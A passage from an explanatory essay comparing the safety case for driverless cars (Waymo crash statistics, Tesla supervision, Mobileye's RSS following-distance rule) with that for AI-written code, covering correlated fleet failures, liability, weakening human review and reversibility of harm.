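Other companies add a safety layer, separate software that checks the network's planned path and can reject it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses large trained networks to interpret the road and plan a path, and says a separate layer in the car validates that path. Nvidia's system for Mercedes-Benz, announced in January 2026, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers, checks plans against formal rules. These descriptions come from the companies, and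 a safety layer may be ordinary code that engineers have tested but not formally verified.

### Crash rates

Waymo has the best published safety record. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo employees compared the company's cars with human drivers. The study covered 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that American regulators require and compared them with human crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. They included crashes regardless of who was at fault.

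| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed, between vehicles at an intersection | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The first two reductions are large enough that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse them. The last interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Deaths are rarer still. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would result in only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the record can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths.

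Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. They counted nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78. An insurer has its own reasons to count carefully, but this study, too, was not independent of Waymo.

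The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car that beats the average driver could still be worse than a careful driver, though these reductions make that less likely. The miles come from places where Waymo chose to operate, and mostly exclude motorways and snow.

This record supports training without a proof for every manoeuvre, but not leaving out a safety layer. Tesla's cars would be a better test of leaving one out, but in 2025 nearly all of them had a driver who was supposed to supervise and take over when necessary. Tesla's published crash rates therefore measure the software and the driver together. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrected 99% of these mistakes, the car would crash once every million miles. Without the driver, the same software could crash a hundred times as often. In October 2025,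 the American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had broken traffic laws, including by running red lights.

Waymo's cars use lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Any of these differences could explain a gap in crash rates, even if the Teslas were fully driverless.

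### One rule about distance

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to specify part of safe driving exactly. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua introduced it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front. If the car behind is travelling at speed v and the car in front at speed w, the distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

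or zero if this is negative. The other letters stand for assumptions:

- ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate before responding.
- b is the braking it can then be relied on to achieve.
- B is the hardest the car in front might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. By then its speed may have risen to v + aρ, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the gap is at least d, the rear car stops before it reaches the front one.

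Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the computer responds in 0.2 seconds, the minimum falls to about 31 metres.

The car can check this rule many times a second with a few multiplications. While the gap is larger than d, the network may choose any action within the assumed limits. When the gap shrinks to d, the car has to brake. As with a planning model and its critic, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network chose its path. Further rules cover sideways movement, right of way and places where the car can't see what is coming. Together, the rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though another driver can still hit it.

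The guarantee fails if the assumed values are wrong. On a slippery road that halves both cars' braking, the minimum in the example rises from 56.5 to 92 metres. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term nearly disappears and the minimum rises to about 81.5 metres. Assuming the worst in every case would make the car leave huge gaps that other drivers would keep moving into. IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such models should make about other road users but leaves the values to developers.

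The rule also needs correct measurements. These usually come from trained networks, which recognise the other car and often estimate its distance, so an exact formula depends on an unverified model. If the network misses the car in front, the formula cannot account for it. Mobileye addresses this with two separate sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. If each misses one vehicle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both would miss the same vehicle once in 100 million. Heavy rain could affect both systems, so the true rate is probably higher.

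RSS is therefore useful in the same way as the no-crash proofs. It rules out one common kind of failure under stated assumptions, but most of what people mean by good driving still depends on training and testing.

### Noticing failures and repairing them

The usual argument for releasing unverified systems is that developers can watch them in use and correct them. This works best when failures are obvious. Yuriy Brun, a computer scientist quoted in Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024), complained that language models present wrong answers as if they were right, and that often "the worst thing you can do is to fail silently". Car crashes are usually noticed, and American companies have to report many of them, but wrong code may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Crash rates are therefore much better evidence about driving than reversal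 rates are about code.

Developers can also release a system in stages. Waymo tested with staff on board before it carried the public without a driver, and it has expanded city by city. A software company can restore the old version if errors rise. Neither precaution helps much with a failure that is too rare to appear in the early stages or that nobody recognises.

Copies of one system also tend to fail together. If 1,000 cars each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day and their failures are independent, about one car fails each day. If they all share the same fault and meet the same conditions, all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000. The average is the same, but emergency services can cope with one stopped car far more easily than with 1,000. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at the same time. Similarly,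 every program that uses a popular software library inherits its bugs.

The same uniformity makes mistakes easier to fix, because one update can improve every car in a fleet, while a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. But an update may not fix the problem. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and that some did so after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Waymo then issued a software recall, which consisted of another update.

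It is often unclear who must pay for a failure. A company that runs a driverless taxi is the obvious party to hold responsible, but the maker of a supervised system can blame the driver for not paying attention. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, one of its older systems. RSS was partly an attempt to settle such disputes in advance by defining which car caused a crash. Open-source software licences generally disclaim liability, and a firm that merged AI-written code without reading it may find it hard to blame anyone else.

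Relying on a person to catch mistakes becomes less safe as the system improves. A driver who has to intervene once in 10,000 miles has little reason to stay alert, and a reviewer who receives twice as many pull requests has less time for each. He et al. found that the typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before, while the number that received comments didn't change. Developers who measure human supervision only by whether somebody clicked "approve" will therefore overestimate the protection it provides.

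The comparison with human error is a strong reply to all of these objections. People write bugs too, and they cause almost all crashes. If the insurance comparison is fair, Waymo's cars prevented about 24 injury claims in 25.3 million miles. A rule that kept them off the road until someone had formally specified safe driving would have allowed those injuries to happen. The argument is weaker for code because the available measures miss many defects, which makes it hard to know whether AI-written code is better or worse than what people would have written.

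It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A company can restore an earlier version of its code, and the bank in the first section can reverse a wrong fee, if they have kept records and notice the error in time. But a company can't make stolen medical records private again, or recover a database if it has also lost the backups. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they responded to collisions, which could protect other pedestrians but couldn't undo the injuries to the one in that crash.

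Developers can decide which actions need a check beforehand by considering how easily each can be undone. A coding agent can safely change a test copy of a program without approval, because developers can discard the copy. A proof or careful human review is much more valuable before the agent deletes customer records or publishes a new version of a widely used library.
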